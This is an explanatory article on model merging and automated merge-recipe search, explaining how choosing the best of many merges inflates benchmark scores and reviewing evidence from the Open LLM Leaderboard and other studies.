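# Benchmark overfitting in searched model merges

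## What is a merge recipe, and how does software search for one?

Model merging makes a new language model out of existing ones without further training. A person picks two or more models, and a program combines their weights or layers by a fixed rule into one ordinary model. Merging takes so little computing power that *mergekit*, a free toolkit from Arcee AI, can do it on a machine with no graphics card. Its users have produced thousands of merges. Mencattini and colleagues reported in *MERGE³* (2025) that about 30% of the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking by the company Hugging Face, were merges.

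The quality of a merge depends on its settings. People used to find good settings by hand, trying dozens of merges and guessing at what had worked. Since 2024, free software has been able to automate this search by building many merges, scoring each one on a set of questions and keeping the best. This creates a risk of benchmark overfitting. The winning model may owe part of its score to those particular questions, and may do worse on others that test the same ability. The size of that part depends on what went into the search.

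### Weights, layers and a shared base

A language model calculates a prediction of what comes next in a text. The weights are the numbers it uses in that calculation. Mistral 7B, a small open model that many merges descend from, has about seven billion of them. The calculation passes through a stack of layers, 32 in Mistral 7B. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP part, which processes each position separately.

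Training sets a model's weights. A developer first trains a base model on a huge amount of text. Other people then fine-tune copies of it, which means training them a little further on narrower material such as conversations, code or mathematics.

Two models fine-tuned from the same base have the same layers, and weights at the same position correspond because they started from the same value and changed only a little. Merging depends on this correspondence. The units within a layer can be reordered, with the neighbouring weights rearranged to match, without changing what the network does. So when two networks are trained from separate random starts, the fifth unit in one has no particular relation to the fifth unit in the other, and averaging their weights usually produces a network that performs much worse than either.

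In their survey, Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, call the shared starting point the most important condition for merging, and they give a bound that helps to explain why. Write $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ for the weights of two models and $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss, a measure of a model's error. Then

$$\mathcal{L}\left(\frac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{2}\right) - \frac{\mathcal{L}(\theta_1)+\mathcal{L}(\theta_2)}{2} \;\le\; \frac{c}{8}\,\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2$$

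where $c$ describes how sharply the loss can curve. The harm that averaging can do grows at most with the squared distance between the two models. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a short way, so models with a common base stay close together and the possible harm stays small. The bound limits the damage. It gives no reason to expect that a merge will beat its parents.

### Ways of combining models

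The models that go directly into a merge are its parents. Linear averaging, the simplest method, takes a weighted average of the parents at every position:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \sum_i \alpha_i\,\theta_i, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

Each $\alpha_i$ is a mixing coefficient, a number that sets how much one parent's weights count.

Task arithmetic works with what fine-tuning changed. It subtracts the base from each parent, scales the differences, and adds them all back to the base:

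$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_i \lambda_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

Here the coefficients $\lambda_i$ need not sum to one. If they do, the base cancels and the formula gives the linear average again.

If a weight is 0.50 in the base, 0.58 in parent A and 0.47 in parent B, an even average of the parents gives 0.525. Task arithmetic with both coefficients at 1 gives 0.50 + 0.08 − 0.03 = 0.55. A coefficient above 1 amplifies what a parent learned, and a negative one subtracts it.

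In that example the parents change the weight in opposite directions, so the two changes partly cancel. TIES is a version of task arithmetic meant to prevent this. It discards the small changes in each parent, chooses the direction with the larger total change at each position, and averages only the changes in that direction. If neither change in the example is small enough to be discarded, TIES keeps only the upward one, and the merged weight is 0.58.

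DARE randomly drops each change with probability $p$ and multiplies the rest by $1/(1-p)$, so that the expected total stays the same. With $p$ at 0.9, parent A's change of 0.08 becomes 0.8 one time in ten and zero otherwise. Two people who follow the same DARE instructions with different random seeds therefore get different models.

SLERP (spherical linear interpolation) blends exactly two models. Averaging two different sets of weights tends to produce weights with a smaller overall magnitude than either set, because a straight line between two points on a sphere passes through the inside. SLERP instead follows the arc along the surface, usually one layer at a time.

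Layer stacking builds a model, which hobbyists call a frankenmerge, by repeating whole layers or interleaving layers from several models without changing their weights. For example, placing the first 24 layers of one 32-layer model before the last 24 layers of another produces a 48-layer model, which is larger and slower than either parent.

A merge recipe specifies the parent models, the merge method, the mixing coefficients and the order of the layers. In mergekit, it is a short text file. Anyone with the file and the parent models can rebuild the merge, except for the random part of a method like DARE.

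Even if the only decision is which of three parents supplies each of 32 layers, there are $3^{32}$ possible recipes, nearly two quadrillion. Mixing coefficients add more. Nobody can try them all, and people are poor at predicting which will work, so it makes sense to search with software.

### What a search needs: questions and a score

Software that searches for a good merge needs a way to compare candidates, and it nearly always uses a benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers and a rule for marking them. GSM8K, for example, consists of school-level maths problems, and HumanEval consists of small programming tasks. A leaderboard ranks models by their benchmark scores.

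Benchmark makers often divide their questions into training, validation and test splits. Developers can train a model on the training split, compare versions of it on the validation split, and measure the finished model on the test split. The final measurement is fair only if nobody has used the test split for anything else.

In an automated recipe search, the number that the software tries to maximise is the fitness score, and the questions behind that number are the search set. In symbols, the search looks for

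$$r^{*} = \arg\max_{r}\; F\big(\text{Merge}(r)\big)$$

where $r$ is a recipe and $F$ is the fitness score of the model it produces. A held-out set is a set of questions that played no part in training the parents or their own ancestors, in the search, or in choosing the final model.

The field uses "held-out" more loosely than this. Song and Zheng, for example, write that mixing coefficients "can be tuned on a held-out set". Once questions have been used to tune the coefficients, they are a search set, and the winning merge's score on them no longer measures performance on fresh material, because the answers have influenced which merge was chosen. This is easy to overlook, since no gradient has passed through the model and ordinary training has not changed any weights.

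### The loop

The basic search loop takes only a few lines of code in the example that comes with Optuna's *Evolutionary LLM Merge Sampler* (2024), an add-on to a general-purpose optimisation library. The program gets a recipe from the sampler, builds the merged model, scores it and passes the score back, and it repeats these steps 100 times. The user supplies the scoring function, `try_model`, which can run any test that returns a number.

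Search tools differ in how they use the scores to propose the next recipes. Many use CMA-ES, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. It is a method for what Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, calls black-box optimisation. The algorithm gets only the scores of the recipes it has tried, without gradients or a list of which questions a merge got wrong.

A recipe with twelve coefficients is a point in a space of twelve dimensions. CMA-ES keeps a cloud of probability in that space and draws its proposals from it:

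$$x_k = m + \sigma\,y_k, \qquad y_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, C)$$

The centre $m$ is the current best guess, the step size $\sigma$ sets how widely the proposals scatter, and the covariance matrix $C$ gives the cloud its shape. One round, or generation, goes like this:

1. Draw a handful of recipes from the cloud, build the merges and rank them by fitness score.
2. Move the centre to a weighted average of the better ones. In one simple scheme that Hansen suggests, a generation of ten would use its best five, with weights in the ratio 5:4:3:2:1, so that the top recipe counts for a third of the new centre.
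3. Stretch the cloud in directions that have paid off. If the winners keep pairing a high coefficient for one parent with a low one for another, later proposals will vary along that diagonal more than across it.
4. Adjust the step size. When the centre has moved the same way several times running, the steps were too timid and the cloud grows. When successive moves cancel each other out, it shrinks.

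Then the next generation starts from the new cloud.

Hansen notes that the algorithm depends only on the ranking of the scores, so doubling every score or compressing them all into a narrow range would change nothing. This makes the method robust, but a merge that beats its rival by one question out of 500 is ranked no differently from one that wins by a hundred. Hansen also warns that the usual step-size rule does not find near-optimal step sizes when the scores are very noisy.

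Noise is hard to avoid because scoring takes so much computation. A search may need hundreds of evaluations, each of which runs a whole language model over the search set. According to Song and Zheng, practitioners often score candidates on a small subset of the validation data during the search and test only the best ones on full benchmarks. They also describe Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next recipe. This can require fewer merges when the search covers only mixing coefficients, but it works poorly for choices such as the order of the layers. Both remedies reduce computing time, but they don't change the source of the questions used for scoring.

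### A worked example: mergekit-evolve

mergekit has its own search program, which uses CMA-ES. In the project's documentation for Arcee AI's *mergekit-evolve*, the company credits the idea to Sakana AI, whose researchers had published an evolutionary search for merge recipes in March 2024. The program covers linear averaging, SLERP, task arithmetic, TIES and the combination of DARE with TIES. Layer stacking is not on its list of methods.

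*Evolutionary Model Merging with MergeKit* (2024), a tutorial by mergekit's creator, Charles Goddard, uses task arithmetic to merge three models descended from Mistral 7B. The parents are Hermes 2 Pro, "a generally good model"; Zephyr 7B beta, for following instructions; and Dan's Adventurous Winds, which is fun to talk to but doesn't use a standard prompt format. An earlier version of the tutorial, Arcee AI's *Evolutionary Model Merging For All*, includes the configuration file, which sets `layer_granularity` to 8. This divides the 32 layers into four groups of eight, and each parent gets one coefficient per group, for a total of 12.

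The user can also add two filters, which give the attention weights, the MLP weights and everything else their own coefficients and triple the total to 36. Arcee AI recommends this for parents with different prompt formats, and notes that it triples the size of the search space. Without layer groups, the example would have only three coefficients. It would have 288 if every layer had its own group and the filters were included.

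By default the program stops after 100 merges, though Arcee AI cautions that the underlying package will "happily go over by 50%". That is not many for CMA-ES. Hansen mentions nine as a small population that still works, and at nine merges a generation, 100 merges allow about eleven generations. Hansen's approximate learning rates for the shape of the cloud shrink with the square of the number of coefficients. For a population of nine, they are roughly 3% a generation with 12 coefficients and about 0.3% with 36. A default run with 36 coefficients therefore ends before the cloud's shape has adapted much, so nearly all the progress has to come from moving the centre, adjusting the step size, and chance in the sampling.

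When the search ends, the program saves the recipe with the highest fitness score of any merge it evaluated, rather than the centre of the cloud, to `best_config.yaml`.

### Where the questions come from

For scoring, mergekit-evolve calls the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a program by the research group EleutherAI that tests models on a large library of standard benchmarks. The user names one or more tasks and can give each a weight. Tasks can be built-in benchmarks or ones the user has written.

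Goddard wrote two. One draws a random sample of questions from the training split of SpartQA, a synthetic dataset about how objects are arranged in space. The other uses a few hundred prompts in the common Alpaca format and checks whether the model stops properly once its answer is complete. The configuration gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.4, so the fitness score is

$$F = 0.6\,s_{\text{spatial}} + 0.4\,s_{\text{format}}$$

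This is a legitimate search set. The search does not use SpartQA's test split, which remains available for a later check. Whether that split would count as held out depends on what the three parents and Mistral 7B saw in training, which the search does not examine.

Changing one line in a text file replaces the spatial task with a benchmark from a public leaderboard. The program still builds merges, ranks them and moves its cloud in the same way, but it now selects for the leaderboard's own test questions. Nothing in the loop distinguishes the two cases, because CMA-ES receives only a list of recipes and a number for each.

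The tool's developers anticipated this problem. In the tutorial, Goddard writes that any benchmark in the harness would work in theory, but declines to optimise on Open LLM Leaderboard scores on the grounds of not being "an evil little gnome". In the documentation, Arcee AI allows built-in tasks, adding "don't be naughty" in parentheses, and says users should be writing custom tasks.

These are only requests, worded jokingly. According to the documentation, built-in benchmarks are valid input, and none of the options it describes would reject one or print a warning. The project's current front page refers readers to the same document for evolutionary merging and adds no safeguard.

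It is hard to say how many people follow the advice. Song and Zheng state that in practice the fitness score is often a composite from the Open LLM Leaderboard, or a benchmark such as GSM8K or HumanEval. That would mean the advice is widely ignored, but they give no count, and a benchmark's name doesn't show which of its questions a search used. GSM8K has a training split with thousands of problems, and a search that uses only those does what Goddard did with SpartQA.

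A mergekit recipe lists the parent models, the merge method, the coefficients and some technical settings, such as the tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces for the model. The task names are in the search's separate configuration file. Someone who downloads a searched merge with its complete recipe can rebuild the model but can't tell from these files which questions were used to select it.

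## Why does choosing the best of many merges inflate its score?

Suppose a recipe search builds 100 merges, scores them all on one benchmark and keeps the best. The best merge gets 64%, and its parents got 60%. The extra four points could be a real improvement, but 100 attempts are also enough to produce a lead that large by luck. The winner may instead have improved only on this benchmark, or one of its ancestors may have trained on the test questions.

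### Four parts of a winning score

As a rough accounting, the winner's score is a sum:

$$S = A + L + B + C$$

$A$ is ability, the accuracy the merge would show on any fair test of the skill. $L$ is selection inflation, $B$ is benchmark specialisation and $C$ is inherited contamination. The sum is only rough because the parts can overlap. For example, if a merge has memorised an answer, luck can't raise its score on that question.

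A benchmark is a sample of the questions its makers could have asked, and some merges happen to suit that sample. Choosing the highest-scoring merge favors these lucky ones, which inflates the winning score. This selection inflation doesn't carry over to questions the search did not use, so testing the merge on those questions will reveal it, even if they come from the same benchmark.

Benchmark specialisation is a real but narrow gain. A merge may get better at choosing among four options, or at ending its answer in the format the marking program accepts, without getting better at mathematics. The gain also appears on new questions in the same format, so detecting it requires a different kind of test of the same skill.

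A merge inherits contamination when one of its ancestors trained on test questions or close copies of them. Benchmark questions that the search didn't use are a poor check for this, because an ancestor that saw half of a public benchmark probably saw the other half too. Detecting it requires questions newer than every ancestor, preferably in the same style as the benchmark, so that a drop in score doesn't also reflect specialisation to that style.

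| Part of the score | Unused questions, same benchmark | New questions, same style | New questions, different kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | stays | stays | stays |
| Selection inflation | goes | goes | goes |
| Inherited contamination | mostly stays | goes | goes |
| Benchmark specialisation | stays | stays | goes |

A new test may also be harder. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) divides the change in a model's score between an old test set and a new one into three parts: the effect of adapting the model to the old questions, the difference between the two sources of questions, and chance in drawing the new ones. Separating the first two requires comparing several models, because a harder test lowers every model's score. If a searched merge and its unsearched parents all drop by five points, the search probably didn't cause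 the drop. Checking for contamination requires models from another lineage, because the parents may be contaminated by the same leaked questions.

### The luck in the best of 100 scores

Let $p$ be a merge's true accuracy, the share it would get right from an endless supply of questions like those in the benchmark. On $n$ randomly drawn questions, the score typically misses $p$ by the standard error:

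$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a merge's true accuracy is 60%, its score on the 817 questions of the TruthfulQA benchmark has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. The error is about as likely to raise the score as to lower it, so the score of a merge chosen in advance is right on average.

The highest of many scores is not right on average. Take $N$ equally good merges with errors $Z_1, \dots, Z_N$, each roughly normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. The winner is the merge with the largest error, so its expected luck is the expected value of $\max_i Z_i$. For any positive number $t$,

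$$e^{\,t\,\mathbb{E}[\max_i Z_i]} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\,t\max_i Z_i}\big] \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\,tZ_i}\big] \;=\; N e^{\,t^2\sigma^2/2}$$

The first step is Jensen's inequality, and the second replaces the largest term with the sum of all of them. Taking logarithms, dividing by $t$ and choosing $t = \sqrt{2\ln N}/\sigma$, which makes the bound as tight as possible, gives

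$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i Z_i\big] \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$$

For 100 merges the right-hand side is $3.03\sigma$, or 5.2 points. This upper bound is loose for small $N$. If the errors are independent, the exact figure for 100 merges is about $2.51\sigma$, or 4.3 points. So if all 100 merges have a true accuracy of 60%, the winner should score about 64.3% in the search and fall back to 60% on fresh questions.

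Luck would add 2.6 points to the winner's score with ten merges and 5.6 points with a thousand. The number of questions matters much more than the number of merges, because quadrupling the questions halves the luck. HumanEval has only 164 tasks, and the same search over 100 merges on a benchmark of that size would add 9.6 points of luck.

### Merges that answer alike

Merges share parents and often make the same mistakes, so it is unrealistic to assume that their errors are independent. If the 817 questions happen to be easy, every merge scores higher, which gives none of them an advantage. Only questions that some merges get right and others get wrong can affect which one ranks first.

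Let $d$ be the share of questions on which two merges disagree, in the sense that one is right and the other wrong. For equally good merges, the difference between their marks on a question is $+1$ or $-1$ with total probability $d$, and otherwise zero. Its variance is therefore $d$, and over $n$ questions the difference between the two scores has variance $d/n$. Each merge contributes half of that, so the part of its error that it doesn't share with the others has standard deviation

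$$s = \sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}}$$

For 100 merges, the winner's expected luck is then about $2.51\,s$. If errors are unrelated and each merge is 60% accurate, two merges disagree on 48% of questions, and the formula gives the same 4.3 points as before. If any two merges disagree on only 10% of questions, $s$ falls to 0.78 points and the winner's expected luck falls to about 2.0 points.

The 10% is only an illustration, but real models do resemble each other. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard benchmark for recognising objects in photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were unrelated. The paper also compared candidates from an automated search over network designs, which is closer to a recipe search.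 Pairs of these models were both right or both wrong 97.5% of the time, although they were so accurate (about 97%) that unrelated mistakes would already have given about 94%.

So far we have assumed that all the merges are equally good, so the winner's whole lead is luck. In a real search some recipes are better than others, and part of the lead is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) shows that, on average, a fraction $h^2$ of the winner's lead over the average candidate is real and the rest is luck, where $h^2$ is the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from real differences. If the true accuracies of the 100 similar merges have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, $h^2$ is about 0.79, and the winner should appear 4.2 points better than the average merge. About 3.3 of those points are real and 0.9 are luck.

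Picking the top scorer is therefore still a sensible way to choose a merge, even though its score is too high. A search can do actual harm when it replaces a good recipe with a worse one that scored higher by luck, but this is far from inevitable. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no such harm in about 60% of the searches over training settings it examined.

Searching by hand also inflates the score. Suppose somebody tries a single change to a recipe and keeps it only if the score goes up. If the change actually makes the merge worse by one standard error of the comparison, it will still look like an improvement about one time in six. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* calculates that in those cases the measured change exceeds the true change by 1.53 standard errors on average.

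### How far the score can drift from the truth

An average says little about an unlucky search. For a guarantee, start with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that one merge's score exceeds its true accuracy by $\varepsilon$ or more to $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The probability that this happens to at least one of $N$ merges is no more than $N$ times as large. This step is the union bound. Setting the result equal to a small probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

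$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 100 merges, 817 questions and $\delta = 0.05$, the gap is 6.8 points, so in at least 95% of such searches no merge will score further than that above its true accuracy. The bound also holds when merges make similar errors, but it overstates the risk because it doesn't account for the similarity.

The simple bound requires all 100 recipes to be fixed before any are scored. An adaptive search such as CMA-ES breaks this condition because it uses early scores to choose later recipes. Those later recipes depend on the search set, so the 100 recipes tried are not all the ones the search might have produced.

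In an extreme case, 100 models answer 817 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. The best of them will score about 54%. If we reverse all the answers of every model that scored below half, each model will have a small edge on these particular questions, about 1.4 points on average. Letting the 100 models vote combines those edges, so the vote will score about 61% on the benchmark but 50% on new questions. With 400 models, the vote would score about 71%, while the best single model would score only about 55%. According to Mania and colleagues, a strategy of this kind can bias a score by up to the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$ after $k$ evaluations, compared with only $\sqrt{\ln(k)/n}$ for fixed recipes. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes a milder version, in which an analyst measures single variables on a reserved set of data, builds a classifier from the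 results, and overfits by testing it on the same data.

CMA-ES moves its centre to a weighted average of the better recipes, which is a little like the vote. But the vote pooled 817 separate answers from each coin-tosser, and CMA-ES averages only a dozen coefficients. These can't set the answer to each question separately, because raising one coefficient changes the merge's behaviour across the whole benchmark, gaining some correct answers and losing others.

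The union bound can also account for this if $N$ counts every recipe the search could reach, not just those it tried. The bound then holds no matter how the search picks its next recipe. Rounding each of the 12 coefficients in Goddard's mergekit example to one of ten settings allows $10^{12}$ recipes, and on 817 questions the guaranteed limit is about 14 points. Counting the possible histories of scores instead, as Mania and colleagues do for a general adaptive search, gives a limit of 64 points for 100 merges, which is too loose to be useful.

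Searches over layer order have more candidates to choose from than searches over coefficients. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, the Sakana AI paper that inspired mergekit-evolve, Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) consider a path of up to 60 steps through the layers of two 32-layer models. At each step the path can go to any of the 64 layers or skip, so there are $65^{60}$ possible paths. Specifying one takes about 361 yes-or-no choices, compared with 40 for one of the $10^{12}$ coefficient recipes. They found this space too large to search, so they fixed the order of the layers, repeated the whole sequence a set number of times and gave each slot an on-off switch. If the sequence appears twice, there are 128 switches.

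By this count, a mergekit search with the optional filters is nearly as large, since its 36 coefficients take about 120 yes-or-no choices to specify. But the recipes are not all equally distinct. A small change to a coefficient usually leaves nearly all the answers unchanged, so thousands of neighbouring recipes are effectively one merge. Removing a layer is a bigger change and more likely to produce a new pattern of right and wrong answers.

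These limits describe the worst case, and a search that aims for good scores by ordinary means may stay far below them.

### What happened to heavily reused test sets

Machine learning researchers worried about this long before anyone automated merging. By the late 2010s, they had spent nearly a decade tuning image classifiers on the same two benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for both, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new sets was 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet and 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10.

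Those drops did not follow the pattern expected from a decade of overfitting. Later models had had more opportunity to adapt to the old images, so they should have lost the most, but they lost less than earlier models. Each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10. The ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that their new images were slightly harder. They recovered the original ImageNet scores almost exactly when they used only the easiest images they had collected.

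Kaggle competitions allow a cleaner test, because the organisers usually split one set of questions at random into a public and a private part. Contestants see their public scores during the competition, and the private scores decide the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions, some with tens of thousands of submissions. Public scores were a good guide to private ones. Even among the top 10% of submissions, where selection should inflate scores most, the inflation was typically below one point of accuracy. The exceptions mostly had very small test sets or non-random splits. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against this kind of overfitting.

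This is reassuring about adaptive search, and it agrees with the arithmetic. On 10,000 questions, the best of 100 equally good merges that disagree on 10% of answers would gain only about 0.6 points by luck. The ImageNet test that researchers had been reusing has 50,000 images. Mania and colleagues calculate that, even without accounting for similarity between models, researchers could score about 257,000 fixed models on it with a 95% probability that every score is within a point of the true value. The results are much less reassuring for a recipe search that uses 817 or 164 questions.

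### Luck on language model leaderboards

Evidence from language models is newer and mostly concerns smaller tests. The best-known dispute is about Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models. The votes determine each model's rating. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies had tested many private variants there and could publish only the best. Meta had tested 27 variants before releasing its Llama 4 models.

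To test the effect of luck alone, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B. The copies received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. The gap is ordinary statistical noise, as LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects, since the error ranges of the two ratings overlap. But this doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that can enter the same model twice and publish the higher rating benefits from that noise.

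LMArena, which runs the site, makes a stronger case about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report a simulation in which ten variants raise the best rating by about 100 points, though elsewhere they give about 50 points for 20 variants. In LMArena's own simulation, 50 variants with 3,000 votes gained about 11 points. *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical note, explains that the variants in the first simulation differ in true quality, so much of the gain comes from finding a better model. The gain from a recipe search also combines a real lead with luck. LMArena adds that new votes after a model's release remove the effect of luck from its rating, but a merge's lucky score on a fixed benchmark is never corrected this way.

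Singh and colleagues also ran an experiment in which a large gain on one test brought little benefit on other tasks, which looks like benchmark specialisation. They fine-tuned models on mixtures with increasing shares of Chatbot Arena data. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a test made of similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and a language model as judge, so the result doesn't show a matching gain on the live site. The gain also came from training, whereas a search over merge recipes can only draw on skills the parent models already have.

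Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much luck inflates the winning score on ordinary benchmarks. They repeatedly drew random subsets of the questions, ranked the models again each time, and measured how far the winners' scores exceeded the same models' scores on the full set. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the two largest estimates came from benchmarks with only 50 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks, the estimate was 0.9 points. More than half of the new records on that benchmark in 2025 beat the previous record by less than that.

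Inflation depends as much on how close the competing scores are as on the size of the test. Xu and colleagues examined two customer service benchmarks, one for retail and one for telecoms, each with 114 tasks and seven models. The estimated inflation was 2.2 points in retail, where the leader had four close rivals, and 0.2 points in telecoms, where the leader was well ahead. A recipe search resembles the retail case because it produces many near-copies of the leading merge.

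Xu and colleagues also checked for luck by choosing a winner on half of each benchmark and scoring it again on the other half. The average error was 2.4 points, and their correction reduced it to 0.7. Keeping the questions secret wouldn't help, because a merge can score well by chance even if nobody has seen them.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of these studies to a recipe search. The researchers used software to search for good prompts for 11 open models, without changing the models' weights, and then picked the best prompt using questions in mathematics and law. The best prompt scored between 1.0 and 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and the search method. That gap overstates the effect of luck, because the reference is a nearly equally weighted average over all the shortlisted prompts, and the best prompt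 may really be better than the average one. For a fairer comparison, they also repeatedly chose a prompt on half of the questions and scored it on the other half. By that measure, the winning score was too high by 0.7 to 0.9 points, and a little of that comes from having only half the questions to choose with.

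## Did merges inflate scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard?

Merging probably inflated scores, at least for the small merges that led the leaderboard in early 2024. Users complained that these models performed far worse than their scores implied, Hugging Face largely agreed, and the maker of one leading merge suspected that it was overfit. But nobody seems to have run an experiment to measure the inflation, and some of the merges may well have been good models.

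### From launch to retirement

The Open LLM Leaderboard began in 2023 as an internal project at Hugging Face. A research team had tried to reproduce published scores and failed, so it built a page where every model answered the same questions in the same format. Outsiders soon started submitting models. Clémentine Fourrier, the leaderboard's maintainer, says in Latent Space's 2024 interview *Benchmarks 201* that the first version tested about 7,400 models, most of them from the community.

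The leaderboard showed four benchmarks in its early months, according to Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, and later six. In June 2024 the company replaced the whole set:

| First version | Second version |
|---|---|
| ARC: school science questions | GPQA: science questions at PhD level |
| MMLU: multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects | MMLU-Pro: a harder MMLU with ten options instead of four |
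| GSM8K: school maths problems | MATH: competition problems, hardest level only |
| HellaSwag: choosing the likeliest continuation of a passage | MuSR: long puzzles, such as murder mysteries |
| Winogrande: working out what a pronoun refers to | BBH: 23 varied tasks in reasoning and language |
| TruthfulQA: questions that invite common misconceptions | IFEval: following exact instructions about format |

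The first version of the leaderboard ranked models by the plain average of their scores on six benchmarks, so gaining six points on one benchmark counted as much as gaining one point on each. The questions and answers were all public.

Merges became a visible problem among 7B models (those with about seven billion weights) near the end of 2023. Around mid-December, ajibawa-2023 complained in *Request for separate Leaderboard for Merged Models* that people put great effort into fine-tuning a model, and then someone merged it with others and took the top places. Hugging Face declined to create a separate leaderboard because some merges were of high quality, but it added a voluntary "merge" tag.

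Researchers also had merges on the leaderboard. *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DARE, reports that one of its merges ranked first among 7B models. In March 2024, Akiba and colleagues described the leaderboard as "now dominated by merged models" and took this as a sign of the method's promise.

Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* gives three reasons for the new benchmarks in 2024. The old ones had become too easy, some contained errors, and some newer models showed signs of contamination, particularly on GSM8K and TruthfulQA. The announcement also mentions highly ranked models that had gone through more than 20 successive steps of fine-tuning or merging. To direct attention to other models, the company introduced a hand-picked list of recommendations and let users vote on which submissions to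 test first.

The second version lasted less than a year. On 14 March 2025, burtenshaw, a Hugging Face employee, announced that the leaderboard was "retired" and recommended several others. In February 2026 the company launched Community Evals. According to Dominguez's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking*, each benchmark can now host its own leaderboard and collect results from individual models' pages.

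### A search with thousands of participants

The people who submitted merges were, in effect, running one recipe search together. Someone would merge two of the current top-scoring models and submit the result, and if it scored well, others would use it as a parent for new merges. The benchmark average was the fitness score, and the leaderboard's questions were the search set.

Hugging Face paid for testing, so submitting a merge to the leaderboard was free. Fourrier says that in mid-2024 testing a 7B model took about two hours, on hardware that would cost about $100 an hour at public prices. At those rates, a private search over 100 merges would have cost around $20,000. Hugging Face ran the tests on spare capacity, so its own cost was lower. Ranking well also brought rewards. Fourrier recalls thank-you messages from startups that had raised money because of their position.

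This search could go further than a single run of mergekit-evolve, which keeps blending the same parents. On the leaderboard, the top-scoring models from one round became the parents of the next, and people fine-tuned some of them in between, which added new material to the search. Any ancestor's quirks could spread to many later models.

The Open LLM Leaderboard also had no final test on private questions, so a merge that scored well by luck kept its score and remained attractive as a parent for further merges. In rishiraj, *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape*, a discussion prompted by one suspect ancestor model, a user wrote that the ranking looked like "a Kaggle leaderboard with a leaked test set". Kaggle contestants, however, are tested on private questions at the end.

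### AutoMerger and its most successful model

In early 2024 Maxime Labonne, who had written popular guides to merging, automated the community's routine with a program called AutoMerger. It picked two models at random from the top 20 in the 7B class, merged them with fixed settings, uploaded the result and started again.

The code of a later version, which merged Llama 3 models with eight billion weights, shows that it involved little tuning. The program drew parents from the top 15 and chose the merge method at random, with a 60% chance of DARE with TIES, 30% of SLERP and 10% of a third averaging method. The SLERP settings were the same every time. The attention weights came from the first parent in the earliest layers and shifted towards the second parent in the last ones, while the MLP weights shifted in the opposite direction. The program then submitted the merge for testing and waited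 three hours before making the next one.

AutoMerger picked parents only from models near the top of the leaderboard, so selection came from the leaderboard ranking. On its own, AutoMerger was not a recipe search, because it never used a merge's score to adjust its settings.

AutoMerger's best-known model, YamshadowExperiment28-7B, was a plain SLERP merge of YamShadow-7B and Experiment28-7B. YamShadow-7B was itself an AutoMerger merge that had reached the top group, and Experiment28-7B came from a series by the developer Yam Peleg. In the spring of 2024, three weeks after its creation, YamshadowExperiment28-7B had led the 7B class for a week.

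On YALL, a leaderboard that Labonne maintained with a partly different set of benchmarks, the model came ninth among the automatic merges. It did not stand out on AGIEval, which uses questions from human exams, or on BigBench, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. Neither benchmark was part of the Open LLM Leaderboard at the time. The model also failed reasoning problems that Labonne gave it, and Labonne concluded that it might be overfitting that leaderboard.

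The drop to ninth place fits selection inflation, but it doesn't show that the merge was worse than its rivals. Labonne noted that the scores on YALL were very close together. If 20 merges are equally good, the one that happens to lead on one set of questions will on average come tenth or eleventh on another.

One result is evidence against inflated scores. YamshadowExperiment28-7B beat all of Labonne's earlier models and some much larger recent ones, including DBRX Instruct, on EQ-Bench, which tests how well models judge the emotions of characters in a dialogue. EQ-Bench was not on the leaderboard either, and a model that had merely adapted to the leaderboard's questions should not have done so well on it. But judging emotions is very different from solving maths problems, so this result doesn't show that the model's other scores are reliable.

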